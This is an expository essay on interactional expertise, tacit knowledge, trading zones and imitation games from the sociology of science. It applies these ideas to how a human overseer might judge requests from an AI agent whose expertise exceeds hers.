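# Interactional expertise and trading zones as partial bridges across expertise gaps

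## Judging someone who knows more than you do

An expertise gap is the difference between what an expert, human or AI, can do and understand in a field and what the person judging that expert can. Such gaps are common. Patients choose between surgeons, and ministers weigh the advice of epidemiologists, without being able to do the experts' work. Sociologists and historians of science have described two ways people work across these gaps. Some outsiders learn to discuss a field fluently without practising it, an ability called interactional expertise. Some groups develop a simplified common language for one joint task, in a setting that the historian of physics Peter Galison called a trading zone.

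The same kind of gap now separates many people from the AI systems whose work they supervise. An agent is an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps and can ask a person for decisions along the way. Its overseer is the person who must approve, refuse or correct what it proposes to do. For example, an agent that maintains a hospital's records software might ask its overseer to approve a change in the order in which two databases update, and attach a page of competent technical reasons. She cannot do this work herself, and learning it would take her years, but the agent needs an answer by the afternoon. The agent is of little use if she refuses every request she cannot follow, and her approval adds nothing if she gives it to every request that sounds competent. To do better, she needs a kind of knowledge that lets her tell a sound request from a bad one without knowing as much as the agent.

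The problem is pressing in late 2026 because AI systems now do work that few people can check. This year they have written proofs in research mathematics that only specialists in the relevant branch can follow, and most overseers have no such specialist at hand.

Governments have long faced a version of this problem. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) pointed out that politicians have to settle technical questions before scientists agree on the answers. It is easy to see in hindsight which experts deserved a hearing, but a minister has to choose them in advance. Collins and Evans concluded that people who study science should say what expertise consists of, instead of judging only in hindsight who had it. An overseer has an advantage over a minister because she can sometimes find out within the hour whether a step worked. But when the damage is slow to appear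 or can't be undone, she is in the same position as the minister.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

An overseer who reads everything experts have written about the agent's field will still miss some of what they know, because they have not written it all down. Tacit knowledge is what people use and pass on by contact but have not put into words, or cannot. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and one of its clearest cases involves a gas laser.

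The device was the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it early in 1970, and other laboratories then wanted their own. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, interviewed their members, and traced the work back to five laboratories in North America. It helped that success was unmistakable, since a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

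By the time of the study, there was a considerable literature on the laser. Nobody Collins had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked at one. Even then, a first visit was often followed by a failed attempt and a second visit.

Visitors picked up, among other things, where to put the capacitor, the component that stores the charge for each pulse. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes it as about the size of a car battery. A builder working from a circuit diagram, which does not show how long the leads should be, would naturally stand it on the bench. The lead to the laser's top electrode was then too long. A long lead has a high inductance, so it opposes sudden changes of current,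 and the laser, which runs on very short pulses, did not work. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its metal frame, which kept the lead short by holding the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. They could do this without knowing why it mattered.

One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the laser electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which a second laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked perfectly well.

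Some failures came from secrecy rather than from knowledge that nobody could express. Some of the scientists were competing and held things back, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done the thing and never enables anyone else to do it. Collins (2000) later classified tacit knowledge into five kinds in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, and such concealment is the first. The other four remain even when everybody is candid. Two experimenters may attend to different variables, so that one fails to mention something the other does not think to ask about. People have to point at some things because words and photographs do not convey them. Some habits matter without anyone having noticed, as the frame did for builders who merely copied it. And people exercise some abilities, such as forming acceptable sentences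 in their native language, without knowing how they do it.

The difference between concealment and the other cases matters a great deal for oversight. A developer can try to prevent concealment by making an agent honest, but a full and truthful request can still lack the one fact the overseer needed, because neither side had any sign that it was important.

Tacit knowledge can become explicit. Physicists later described the capacitor problem in terms of inductance, and anyone can now read about it. Collins and Thorne add that scientists keep trying new things, so new tacit knowledge develops as the old is written down, and the written record lags furthest behind practice where the work is newest.

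Contact can also give people grounds for trust, which may matter more to an overseer than skill. The 2000 paper's title refers to one such case, involving sapphire. A team at Moscow State University had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time once set in motion. The quality factor, which is higher the more slowly the vibration dies away, had reached 400 million in Moscow but never exceeded about 50 million anywhere else. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian experimenter then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced the high figure. Yet after a few days in Moscow the Glasgow group were convinced that the Russians were right, and months of further failure did not change their minds. In June 1999, with the same Russian back in their laboratory, they measured a quality factor above 100 million.

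The group's leader told Collins that he had believed it because the visitor would predict that some change would make the reading worse, and it did. A judge can check such predictions without having the expert's skill. But the Glasgow physicists were experimenters in the same line of work and could recognize careful practice. Someone from outside physics might not have noticed the care in how the visitor handled a thread.

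### Five rungs of knowledge

If knowledge of a field comes partly from its literature and partly from its people, an outsider can have more or less of each kind. Collins and Evans rank the possibilities in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007).

The lowest rung is "beer-mat" knowledge, meaning isolated facts. *Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in Physics World, describes it as enough for a pub quiz. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the same book, gives the example that knowing the rule for the bishop does not make someone a chess player. The next rung is popular understanding, which comes from serious journalism and popular books. Someone who has read a good book on gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, can explain what the very large instruments that detect them are for and roughly how they work. Popular understanding is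 adequate for settled science but a poor guide to anything that specialists still dispute.

The third rung is primary source knowledge, Collins and Evans's term for what people learn from a field's own papers. Someone with a general education can gain it by working through the professional journals, without any contact with the specialists. A patient who reads the clinical trials on her own illness is on this rung.

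Interactional expertise, the fourth kind, is fluency in a field's language gained through long conversation with its practitioners. Practitioners have it too, but the interesting cases are people who have it without being practitioners. Collins uses himself as an example. By the time of *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins 2016), he had followed gravitational-wave physicists for more than forty years. For ten of those years, starting in the mid-1990s, he went to most of their conferences and emailed them continually. By the late 1990s he could discuss their physics with them at a technical level, though he had never built any apparatus or done any of the calculations. He thinks that managers of large scientific projects rely mainly on the same ability, since they must choose between technologies they don't work on from day to day.

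The highest level of expertise is contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it. A physicist who designs the suspensions for a detector's mirrors has it, at least in that specialty.

Critics have found a ladder of this kind too simple because it measures depth in a single field. The Physics World reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who can talk like a specialist, because doing any physics teaches things that talking about it does not. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the scheme makes sense when a problem clearly belongs to one specialty, but less sense when several have competing claims to it. The hospital agent's request could easily be a problem of the second kind, involving both databases and what happens on a ward.

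### Why papers are not enough

The step from the third rung to the fourth is the one an overseer is most likely to underrate, because reading the literature feels responsible. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, told members of the second chamber of parliament that scientists had published a great deal on the toxicity of the anti-retroviral drug AZT. He urged them to look it up on the internet so that everyone could start from the same information. The papers were real, and some were by scientists who had once led the field. But specialists no longer took the papers seriously, and a newcomer could not learn this by reading them. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) discusses the speech and repeats an estimate that 10,000 avoidable deaths followed.

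The parliamentarians lacked domain-specific discrimination, the ability of insiders to tell which people, papers and claims in their field deserve attention. Collins and Thorne argue that specialists acquire it over a long apprenticeship, mostly through conversation. Little of this knowledge is published, because scientists seldom write refutations of work they have decided to ignore.

To test how well a reader could judge a paper from its text alone, Collins and colleagues used the screening software of the main server on which physicists post papers before publication. The software compares the vocabulary and style of a submission with those of accepted work, and over one year it had flagged 88% of the physics submissions that human moderators went on to reject. The researchers gave it a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, who founded the search for gravitational waves with instruments on Earth,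 and the software let it through. Weber's result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been right, but hardly any specialist had believed his detections since about 1975, and when Collins asked around the field he found nobody who had even read the paper.

This small exercise used four hand-picked papers, with software standing in for a diligent lay reader, and it doesn't show what current AI systems could detect. The software would have flagged a different paper that the physicists had ignored, so the text sometimes reveals problems. Weber's paper is harder to judge because it looks respectable throughout but had no standing among people who knew the field.

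### Two partial bridges

Interactional expertise bridges the gap by changing the overseer while leaving the field as it is. She would spend a long time talking with people who do the agent's kind of work, until she could follow their arguments and hold her own in them. She could then use what she had learned on requests that nobody had foreseen, because she would know the field's language well enough to ask new questions in it.

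Interactional expertise is only a partial bridge because, as Collins and Evans (2015) point out in *Expertise Revisited I*, talk gives an understanding of a practice without the ability to carry it out. A fluent overseer might see that a request was odd and still be unable to check it by redoing the work. She also could not train anyone else to do it. Two of the laser builders had tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Fluency also takes years to acquire, and Collins and Evans suspect that it fades or drifts once a person loses touch with practitioners, an idea they say still needs testing.

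In a trading zone, groups largely keep their own concepts and develop a shared language. They can coordinate on a limited task without agreeing on what its elements mean. Social workers, psychiatrists and lawyers who decide a case together need common terms for risk and consent, but they can settle on these without learning one another's professions. The shared vocabulary may stay small, or it may grow into a restricted working language and eventually a full one. An overseer and an agent might similarly share a fixed vocabulary for one type of request, with terms, for example, for what the step would change, whether anyone could reverse it and what the agent had checked. A new overseer could learn this vocabulary in days.

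Such a language covers only the task at hand, so it doesn't help the overseer with requests outside that task. Even within the task, the two sides may use a word differently without noticing. One may take "checked" to mean a full test, and the other a glance at a log. Collins and Evans complain that writers invoke trading zones to soothe worries about communication without looking at how any particular exchange works. Overseers could easily be just as careless and mistake a form with familiar headings for understanding.

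## Understanding a field through its language alone

Long conversation with practitioners is worth an overseer's time only if she can learn enough from it to judge their work. Collins and Evans think she can, and that in principle she can match a practitioner in everything except doing the work. They have changed their definition of interactional expertise several times since 2002, and the wording matters because a loose definition includes people who have learned far less.

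### How the definition changed

In 2002, Collins and Evans began with their own colleagues, sociologists who study a science from outside. They placed interactional expertise between no expertise and contributory expertise, and defined it as enough expertise "to interact interestingly with participants" and carry out a sociological analysis of the science. Many sociologists of science at that time treated "expert" as a label that people award one another. Collins and Evans hoped that these colleagues would accept that expertise is real once they considered how hard they had worked to acquire their own.

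Being able to hold an interesting conversation with specialists was a weak standard for interactional expertise, since a good listener might manage it with physicists after a month. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, set a stricter standard. He defined interactional expertise as the ability to converse expertly about a skill without being able to practise it, learned by joining in the talk of those who can. He placed it between knowledge that people can state formally and embodied skill.

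*Rethinking Expertise* (2007) shortened this to expertise in a specialism's language "in the absence of expertise in its practice". Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, stress that the term now covered only people with full command of the language. But the 2007 wording left out practitioners, even though they speak the language of their own field, and Collins included them again in 2011.

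By 2015, Collins and Evans were using "interactional expertise" in three senses. The general sense is the ability to speak a practice language, the spoken language that grows up around a practice such as tennis or gravitational-wave physics. Special interactional expertise belongs to people who make a particular effort to learn a practice language without taking part in the practice, such as sociologists, high-level journalists and sports coaches who never played. Ubiquitous interactional expertise is what members of large social groups pick up about one another in everyday life, as men and women do about experiences they cannot share. An overseer who set out to learn an agent's field would be seeking the special kind.

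In the general sense, practitioners also have interactional expertise. A physicist who designs mirror suspensions for a gravitational-wave detector has to understand the people who build its lasers and analyse its data, without doing that work herself. Collins and Evans argue that specialists must learn about one another's practices through talk to coordinate their work, and that most of any specialist's expertise is therefore interactional. This is a better reason to take the idea seriously than the example of one unusual sociologist. But it doesn't show that a sociologist can do the same, because the specialists in a detector project also share years of training in physics.

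### From language to practice

For years Collins and Evans told audiences that the idea came from Collins's fieldwork among physicists in the late 1990s. When they searched their old computer files, they found it earlier, in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Collins had set it out in a 1996 review of a book by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who held that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. The argument can be put in four steps:

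1. A group's language and its practices together give rise to its way of life, including the concepts its members think with.
2. An individual can learn the language without taking part in the practices.
3. The language carries much of the group's tacit knowledge, as well as the things its members could write down.
4. An individual can therefore understand the practices without taking part in them.

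The starting point is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins accepted this about a society of talking lions, which would have no use for our concept of a chair because lions' knees do not bend as ours do. But he thought that a lion cub with the capacity for speech, brought up among people, would learn to recognize chairs as it learned to talk, because the people it talked with could sit on them. On this view, bodies shape a language through the community that speaks it, and a newcomer can learn that language without having the same kind of body. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. A group needs both the language and the practice, but an individual member may have only the language.

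The claim that language carries tacit knowledge is the step most open to doubt, because learning a language made up only of words, grammar and statements would teach someone no more about the practice than a textbook could. Collins and Evans reply that speaking is itself a skilled social activity, which people learn by doing it with others who already do it well. Newcomers who join a laboratory's conversations learn which worries people take seriously and which they dismiss, though nobody states these as rules. Collins learned in this way that gravitational-wave physicists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper, even though it looked respectable.

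Collins and Evans's conclusion covers only the understanding that a person can show in conversation and technical judgements. The laser builders' failures are therefore not evidence against it, since the builders needed a laser that worked. The conclusion would be in doubt if people who had built a laser could answer questions about lasers that nobody else could learn to answer through conversation, however much they had.

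### The strong interactional hypothesis

Collins and Evans propose the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person with interactional expertise alone can, in principle, match a practitioner in any test made only of language. They offer it as what the philosopher Karl Popper called a bold conjecture, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence so that people will try to refute it.

Refuting the hypothesis would take someone who had every opportunity to learn the language but whom practitioners could still pick out by verbal questions alone. To support it, someone would have to pass such a test after learning everything through talk, without watching or handling anything. Collins and Evans admit that both kinds of person are rare. If someone fails, a defender can nearly always say that they had not talked to practitioners for long enough, and a critic can nearly always say that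 anyone who passed must have seen something useful along the way. Collins and Evans did not really believe the hypothesis themselves in 2007, when they tested blind people to find where it broke down, and they were surprised that it held.

An overseer doesn't need the full hypothesis to be true. She needs only enough fluency to catch bad requests, even if a practitioner might outdo her in a long examination. But if some questions can be answered only by practitioners, it would help her to know which ones.

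### An argument about noise

The fullest record of what such fluency involves is an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). A LIGO detector splits a laser beam and sends the two halves down long arms at right angles to each other, where mirrors send the light back. A passing gravitational wave makes the arms differ very slightly in length, and anything else that disturbs the reading is called noise.

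LIGO's full-size detectors had 4-kilometre arms, and the project had tried the technique on a prototype with 40-metre arms. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the project's scientists had not yet learned enough about noise from the prototype to justify machines costing $100 million. Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

Barish's answer looked decisive. The prototype could already register a movement of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. A gravitational wave stretches an arm in proportion to its length, so an arm a hundred times as long moves a hundred times as much, and the same noise matters a hundred times less. That was equivalent to improving the prototype's sensitivity to 10⁻²¹ metres, which was what LIGO needed. Barish said there might be an unexplained factor of two in the noise, but not a factor of twenty, and he called the rest engineering.

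Collins needed to know what the sensitivity figure measured and why a longer arm helped, but an attentive reader of a good popular book could have known that too. When he later annotated the transcript for readers of his own book on the field, he stopped at this point to challenge them to work out what he should say next. He told them that if they could, his long stay among the physicists might not have been necessary. He cut the annotated transcript from the published book because of its length.

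Collins asked how the prototype had been set up, and whether it had been "power-recycled" when it produced the figures. Barish said it had not. Power recycling uses an extra mirror to send escaping laser light back into the instrument, so that more light circulates in the arms. Barish had not mentioned it in his argument. To ask the question, Collins had to know that the technique existed and that the large detectors would depend on it. He also had to suspect that the prototype's noise measurements had been made without it.

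Collins then asked why LIGO needed power recycling at all if extra length was enough. Barish explained that the large instrument needed more light to reach the limit set by shot noise, the random variation caused by light arriving as separate photons. The answer was correct, but it meant that the two machines differed in something besides length. This gave Collins grounds to challenge Barish, provided he noticed that the answer did not fit with Barish's earlier one.

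Collins asked Barish whether some noise could depend on the instrument's configuration, and Barish said "Of course". Collins then asked whether recycling the light could introduce noise that the prototype's measurements did not include. Barish agreed that it could, but he distinguished fundamental noise, which would be a real threat to the design, from "technical noise", which came from how well people bounced the light around. Technical noise was boring and took hard work, he said, and the prototype team had not been very good at dealing with it. Collins replied that LIGO's previous director, Robbie Vogt, had found that unexpected noise appeared whenever the configuration changed. Barish classed that as technical noise too.

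Collins had learned Vogt's opinion, like Spero's, through contact with the physicists, and had used it at the right moment. He showed that Barish's case rested both on scaling up and on a judgement that hard work would overcome whatever noise the new configuration brought. Collins did not show that the judgement was wrong, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he could have settled the matter. LIGO made the first detection of a gravitational wave in 2015, with upgraded instruments.

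The exchange is limited evidence, because Collins published and annotated it himself to illustrate his own ability, and he was arguing a physicist's case. But an overseer could use the skill it shows. If an agent reports that a change worked on a small test system and will therefore work on the hospital's live records, a good overseer would ask what else differs between the two.

Collins managed all this without doing the mathematics. He examined how much mathematics physicists need in a paper on mathematical understanding, summarized in Cardiff University's *Publications*. He collected anecdotes about physicists who worked without much mathematics, and read a passage of physics first without working through the equations and then with them. He also asked physicists how thoroughly they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. He concluded that physics as a whole needs mathematics,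 but that not every physicist has to be an accomplished mathematician, because they can rely on one another. An overseer could rely on others in the same way only if somebody else had checked the equations.

### The body and the case of Madeleine

Dreyfus thought people become experts through bodily practice, while Collins thought they do so by joining a community. Both sides repeatedly discussed a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described under the name Madeleine. She was blind and had been almost totally disabled from birth, yet by Sacks's account she spoke with complete fluency. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, cited her against Dreyfus as proof that language does not require a normal human body. Collins agreed, but still thought computers could not be intelligent because nobody could socialize them.

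The philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine did have a body. It gave her experiences, such as a sense of front and back, from which she could extrapolate to others she had never had. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, a four-part exchange (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), he challenged Collins to explain how something with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that his evidence showed less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he pointed out that the body in Selinger's argument was vestigial, and said the useful research question was how much people's ability to become socialized declines as their bodies can do less. Dreyfus thought both men had a point, but still held that full understanding needs bodily engagement. In a later chapter, *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), Collins argued that language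 is at least as important to our understanding as bodily practice, and often more so.

Selinger's challenge seems easier to answer now that language models converse fluently without bodies. They learned from text written by people with bodies, which fits Collins's view of how an individual acquires a community's language, although he did not expect computers to do this.

Rodrigo Ribeiro and his colleague Lima revisited Madeleine's case. They pointed out that people had fed, washed and carried her, and that she had been a daughter and a friend who could complain about a bad day or ask for a doctor. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept this description for the sake of argument, but ask how else, other than through conversation, she could have understood parts of other people's lives that her body kept her from experiencing. This is a good reply, but nobody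 tested how much Madeleine understood, and Collins and Evans had themselves called Sacks an unreliable source on this question because he was writing for another purpose.

In a 2015 footnote, Collins and Evans conceded that the strong interactional hypothesis needs modification because certain congenital conditions affect early brain development. Someone born with such a condition might lack something that talk cannot supply. The blind people in their experiments had lost their sight in early childhood, so the results do not show whether the hypothesis holds for people who have never seen.

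Schilhab, in *Derived embodiment and imaginative capacities in interactional expertise*, draws on neuroscience and cognitive psychology to argue that competent use of language already involves the body indirectly. In earlier work, she asked how anyone could understand hammering without having seen a hammer or felt one hit their thumb. If she is right, fluent outsiders draw on their general bodily experience when they follow talk about a practice. That would change how we explain interactional expertise more than it would limit who can have it.

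Little of this counts against a human overseer, because she has an ordinary body and a lifetime of experience to extrapolate from. For her, the more important question is whether she also has to see the agent's kind of work, or try it, to understand it.

### Watching the work

Ribeiro studied three interpreters who supported the transfer of technology from a Japanese steel company to a Brazilian one for more than thirty years. To translate, they had to be fluent in the language of steel-making as well as in Japanese and Portuguese. But they had learned the language of steel-making close to the work, and Ribeiro concluded that this "physical contiguity" undoubtedly made interactional expertise easier to acquire.

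He later distinguished three types of immersion: talk alone, talk combined with seeing the practice, and doing the practice. He and Lima argued that the type of immersion determines what a person can understand. They added that nobody had produced an example of someone who became fluent through talk alone. Collins did not qualify, because he had visited the detectors.

Collins and Evans replied that their critics had confused what is efficient with what is necessary. Trainees in the Brazilian studies had found it helpful to see their future workplace. But none of their courses had relied on conversation alone to make them fluent, so the results could not show that conversation alone would have failed.

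Collins and Evans also doubted that being near equipment teaches a visitor much. A visitor to a LIGO site sees a control room full of screens and concrete covers about 20 feet high that run for two and a half miles in each of two directions. Collins does not understand most of the displays. He went mainly because the people he needed to talk to were there.

For a while Collins thought Francis Halzen was a striking example of someone who had learned through talk alone. Halzen, a theoretical physicist and the director of IceCube, a $270 million detector buried in the ice at the South Pole, had never been to the South Pole. But when Collins telephoned him, he learned that Halzen had often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers built the components. Halzen said that he had gone there to talk to the engineers and had not needed to be close to the apparatus. His case shows how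 hard it is to find anyone who has learned through talk alone.

Another of their examples concerns TAMA, a detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed laser light scattering off the inside of the tube enclosing the beam. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without changing the output. At a conference in Kyoto, Collins repeated this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, who had believed the scattered-light explanation, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself. He thinks it makes no difference, since Sanders certainly had not shaken it and was convinced by a description.

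The example shows that a person can learn the result of a physical test through words. But Sanders already knew enough physics to understand the result, and he had not learned that physics from talk alone.

Collins and Evans are right that Ribeiro's evidence does not refute the strong hypothesis, though that is partly because few people could put it to the test. An overseer has a more practical interest, and she should watch the work being done if that would make her fluent sooner.

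### Learning in a classroom

Goddiksen, another critic, asked in 2014 whether learners need to spend time with leading practitioners. Physics students pick up much of their technical vocabulary through courses and exercises, often from teaching assistants. Goddiksen saw no reason in principle why people could not gain basic interactional expertise from primary sources alone. If so, an overseer could reach that level without years of conversation with practitioners.

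Reyes-Galindo and Duarte answer with a later and simpler classification of tacit knowledge that Collins published in 2010. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, such as the unstated step that solves a textbook problem. Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte agree with Goddiksen that a student can acquire both through exercises and persistence. But collective tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which problems are worth working on and which papers are out of date, belongs to a community, and a person has to take part in that community to acquire it. Collins has suggested that he would be more likely than a half-trained graduate student to recognize an important problem in gravitational-wave physics, though perhaps not an important solution.

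Part of this answer is true by definition, because Reyes-Galindo and Duarte make immersion essential to interactional expertise. Somebody who learned to talk like a physicist in any other way would not have it, however well she talked. The comparison with the graduate student would be evidence if anyone had tested it, but Collins offered it as a judgement about his own field. The harm that followed from Thabo Mbeki's reading on AZT supports the answer more strongly.

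Both sides accept that a learner at an early stage can partly follow experts, provided the experts make an effort. A course might take an overseer that far. That could be enough to ask for an explanation, but not to notice when an explanation given confidently relies on discredited work.

Goddiksen also suggested that interactional experts might attach their own meanings to a field's terms and still interact well with its members. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reject this because interactional experts, by definition, share the community's meanings. Cooperation without shared meanings counts as a trading zone instead.

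### How far the term should stretch

Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, complained early on that Collins was putting very different people on the same level, since activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators all seemed to have the same kind of knowledge. They thought a stricter concept would be more valuable. They were also interested in interactional experts' special skills, such as translating between communities. Collins and Evans call these skills a reasonable subject for research but keep them separate from the basic idea of interactional expertise, which concerns what a person can understand.

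Collins and Evans came to share the worry that the concept was being stretched too far. In 2015 they warned that a broader definition proposed by Plaisance and Kennedy risked creating an "interactional expertise lite" that would let people claim a say in technical debates merely because they held strong views. They suggested asking how long a person has spent in conversation with the experts, and whether she can tell credible papers from the rest without anyone explaining the difference.

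They also gave a rough scale of exposure. People who are blind have spent their lives among sighted speakers, and people with a chronic illness may have spent much of theirs talking about it. Collins comes next, with ten years among the physicists, followed by an ordinary fieldworker, who might have one or two. An overseer who has attended a month of briefings would be far down this scale.

Their ubiquitous sense, however, broadens the term. They count men and women as having interactional expertise in each other's lives, and they admit that the term then risks covering all of language. They try to limit it to talk that gives people a practical understanding of something they do not do themselves.

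*Rethinking Expertise* already allowed for degrees of fluency, and others have proposed a separate name, "interactional competence", for the lower ones. *Developing a Theoretical Scaffolding for Interactional Competence* discusses projects that place humanities scholars in laboratories to work with scientists. These scholars aim to learn enough for useful conversation, and the chapter argues that calling this interactional expertise is inappropriate. "Competence" would also be a more accurate word for what most overseers could hope to reach.

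### A language that depends on practitioners

Collins and Evans call interactional expertise on its own parasitic, because a fluent outsider depends on a language that other people create and maintain by doing the work. There would be no language of tennis without tennis players. Physicists could argue about noise in power-recycled interferometers because some of them had built interferometers and found the noise, and Collins could join in because they talked about it. A thousand people as fluent as Collins could not have produced that conversation without any physicists. When someone at TAMA found that shaking the tube made no difference, the result added something new to the discussion of scattered light, and everybody else could learn it by hearing about it.

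This account of where such a language comes from is hard to fault. Collins and Evans also suspect that an outsider's fluency fades without contact, but they have not measured the decline. Goddiksen disputed that practice languages are parasitic at all, a challenge that Collins and Evans found unconvincing. Historians can discuss in detail crafts that nobody practises any more, so a language can clearly outlive the work it describes, but these historians have no practitioners left to correct their mistakes.

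## Testing fluency with imitation games

Claims to fluency are hard to check in ordinary conversation because polite experts make allowances for outsiders. Since 2004, Collins and Evans have checked them with the imitation game, in which a judge from a group questions a member and a pretender and tries to tell them apart by their answers. They wanted to know who could pass and whether the strong interactional hypothesis was correct. An overseer can learn at least as much from how well the judges performed, because she has to judge too.

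### How a game works

The mathematician Alan Turing took the idea from a parlour game in which a hidden man and a hidden woman answered written questions while one pretended to be the other. In 1950 he proposed letting a computer do the pretending. Collins and Evans went back to human players. In a game about colour vision, three people sit apart and exchange typed messages:

1. The judge, who sees colours normally, writes a question that she expects to show who else does.
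2. The question goes to a member, who also sees colours normally and answers naturally, and to a pretender, who is colour-blind and answers as if he were not.
3. The judge compares the two answers without knowing who wrote which, and asks more questions, typically six to eight in all.
4. She says which player she thinks is the member, how confident she is, and why.

A judge may fail to identify the pretender because the pretender is fluent or because the game is too hard for any judge. Collins and Evans therefore also reverse the roles as a control, with a colour-blind judge, a colour-blind member and a pretender who sees colours. They call this the "identify" condition because they expect the judge to identify a pretender who has had little contact with colour-blind people. The original version is the "chance" condition, where they expect the judge to do no better than guessing.

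Judges who cannot tell the players apart will still be right about half the time, so a plain count of correct answers overstates their ability. One way to correct for this is to subtract the wrong identifications from the right ones and divide by the number of games. If judges are right in 60 games out of 100 and wrong in 40, the result is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Subtracting this from 1 gives the pretenders a pass rate of 80%, where 100% would mean that the judges did no better than chance.

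Measuring such a rate well takes many games. In the late 1980s Collins tried to prove that women were better than men at detecting men who pretended to be women, but failed. Collins and Evans later attributed the failure to a small difference and a crude design. They later won a European grant of €2.26 million to run games in several countries between 2011 and 2016. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), an early aim was to find out how large a sample had to be for repeated runs in the same place to give similar results. The earlier experiments on colour, pitch and sight were far smaller.

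### Passing for the majority

In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) began with colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Collins explained in an interview, Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, that they chose colour-blind people because such people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. Judges who saw colours could not tell the colour-blind pretenders from people with normal colour vision. People with perfect pitch are likewise surrounded by the talk of people without it, and Collins implies that they were better at pretending to lack the ability than others were at pretending to have it. In these experiments, judges could identify only the pretenders who had not been immersed in the other group's language.

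Blindness was a harder test because sight is involved in so much of what people do and say. Blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. The groups were small, so the gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone.

Collins and Evans attribute the gap to a difference in exposure. A blind person hears sighted people talk every day about what they see and has to make sense of it to get along with them, but few sighted people spend much time talking with anyone who is blind.

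Ribeiro and Lima thought that the results revealed more about the judges than about the pretenders. Colour-blind people know that others wrongly imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamp. A colour-blind judge can therefore ask about traffic lights and see whether the pretender makes that mistake. People who see colours have rarely had to think about what is peculiar to their own experience, so they find it harder to come up with a question that would expose a pretender.

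Collins and Evans accepted part of this. They now think all three players affect the outcome, and that judges from a dominant group may ask poor questions. But they point out that the pretender still has to produce plausible answers. They also argue that a colour-blind judge who knows what other people believe about colour-blindness must have learned it by talking with them, so this knowledge is itself interactional expertise. Both replies are fair, but reversing the game changes the judge as well as the pretender, so the gap between 86% and 13% reflects both the pretenders' fluency and the quality of the questions they faced.

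When the smaller group does better, the reason is not always the same. In later games in South Africa, white players understood black South Africans much better than black players understood them. White South Africans are a small minority, so this result could be predicted from how often members of each group meet the other. But they also held power for a long time, and researchers in the United States had argued that the less powerful group understands the other better. Collins suggested that changing power relations might be responsible, and his group was still studying the question in 2016.

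### The same question for everyone

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) gave every player the same task to remove the effect of good and bad questions. Eight blind and eight sighted people imagined crossing a street at traffic lights and described aloud what they would do. Each did it once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. The researchers then gave the transcripts, one at a time, to 221 judges, who decided whether each was genuine.

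The descriptions show the kind of detail a pretender misses. A sighted person asked to imagine being blind could think of listening for traffic, finding the button and feeling the road markings with a cane. One blind speaker, who used a guide dog, wanted the cars in the nearest lane to be going straight ahead because they would act as a shield from cars turning left. The speaker also lined up with the straight part of the kerb, and kept going if the lights changed halfway, since a driver might already be pulling out behind.

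Arsal and colleagues used a statistic called sensitivity to measure how well judges separated genuine descriptions from imitations. Sensitivity is 0 for guessing and rises as judges improve. For a judge who favors neither answer, a sensitivity of 0.94 corresponds to being right about 68% of the time, and 0.44 to about 59%.

| Judges | Detecting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Detecting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
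|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Mobility specialists teach blind people to get about safely, and half of those in the study had done so for at least 13 years. They were better than the other sighted judges at detecting sighted pretenders and worse than the blind judges, as the theory predicts, but their lead over sighted people who seldom met anyone blind was too small to rule out chance. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that working alongside a group is enough to learn to judge what its members say.

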